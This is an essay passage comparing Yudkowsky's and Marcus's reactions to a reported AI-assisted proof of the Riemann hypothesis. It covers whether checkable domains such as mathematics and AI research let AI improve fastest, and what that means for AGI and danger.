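Both men responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works. He argued that before the proof, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That answers the objection that AI was only solving whichever famous problems suited it. He also thought the methods would make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

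In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months, and that the two had relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which impressed everyone but led to little else. He also said he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

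His point about human guidance is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's system needed only about a week to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. His point about checking is stronger, since the laboratory trial with novices also suggests that success on tests doesn't always carry over to practical work.

Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much that covers. Much of AI research is easy to test. If AI can improve AI this way, it could become dangerous even if its novels were still mediocre. Marcus could then win his bet with Brundage even though Yudkowsky was right about the danger.
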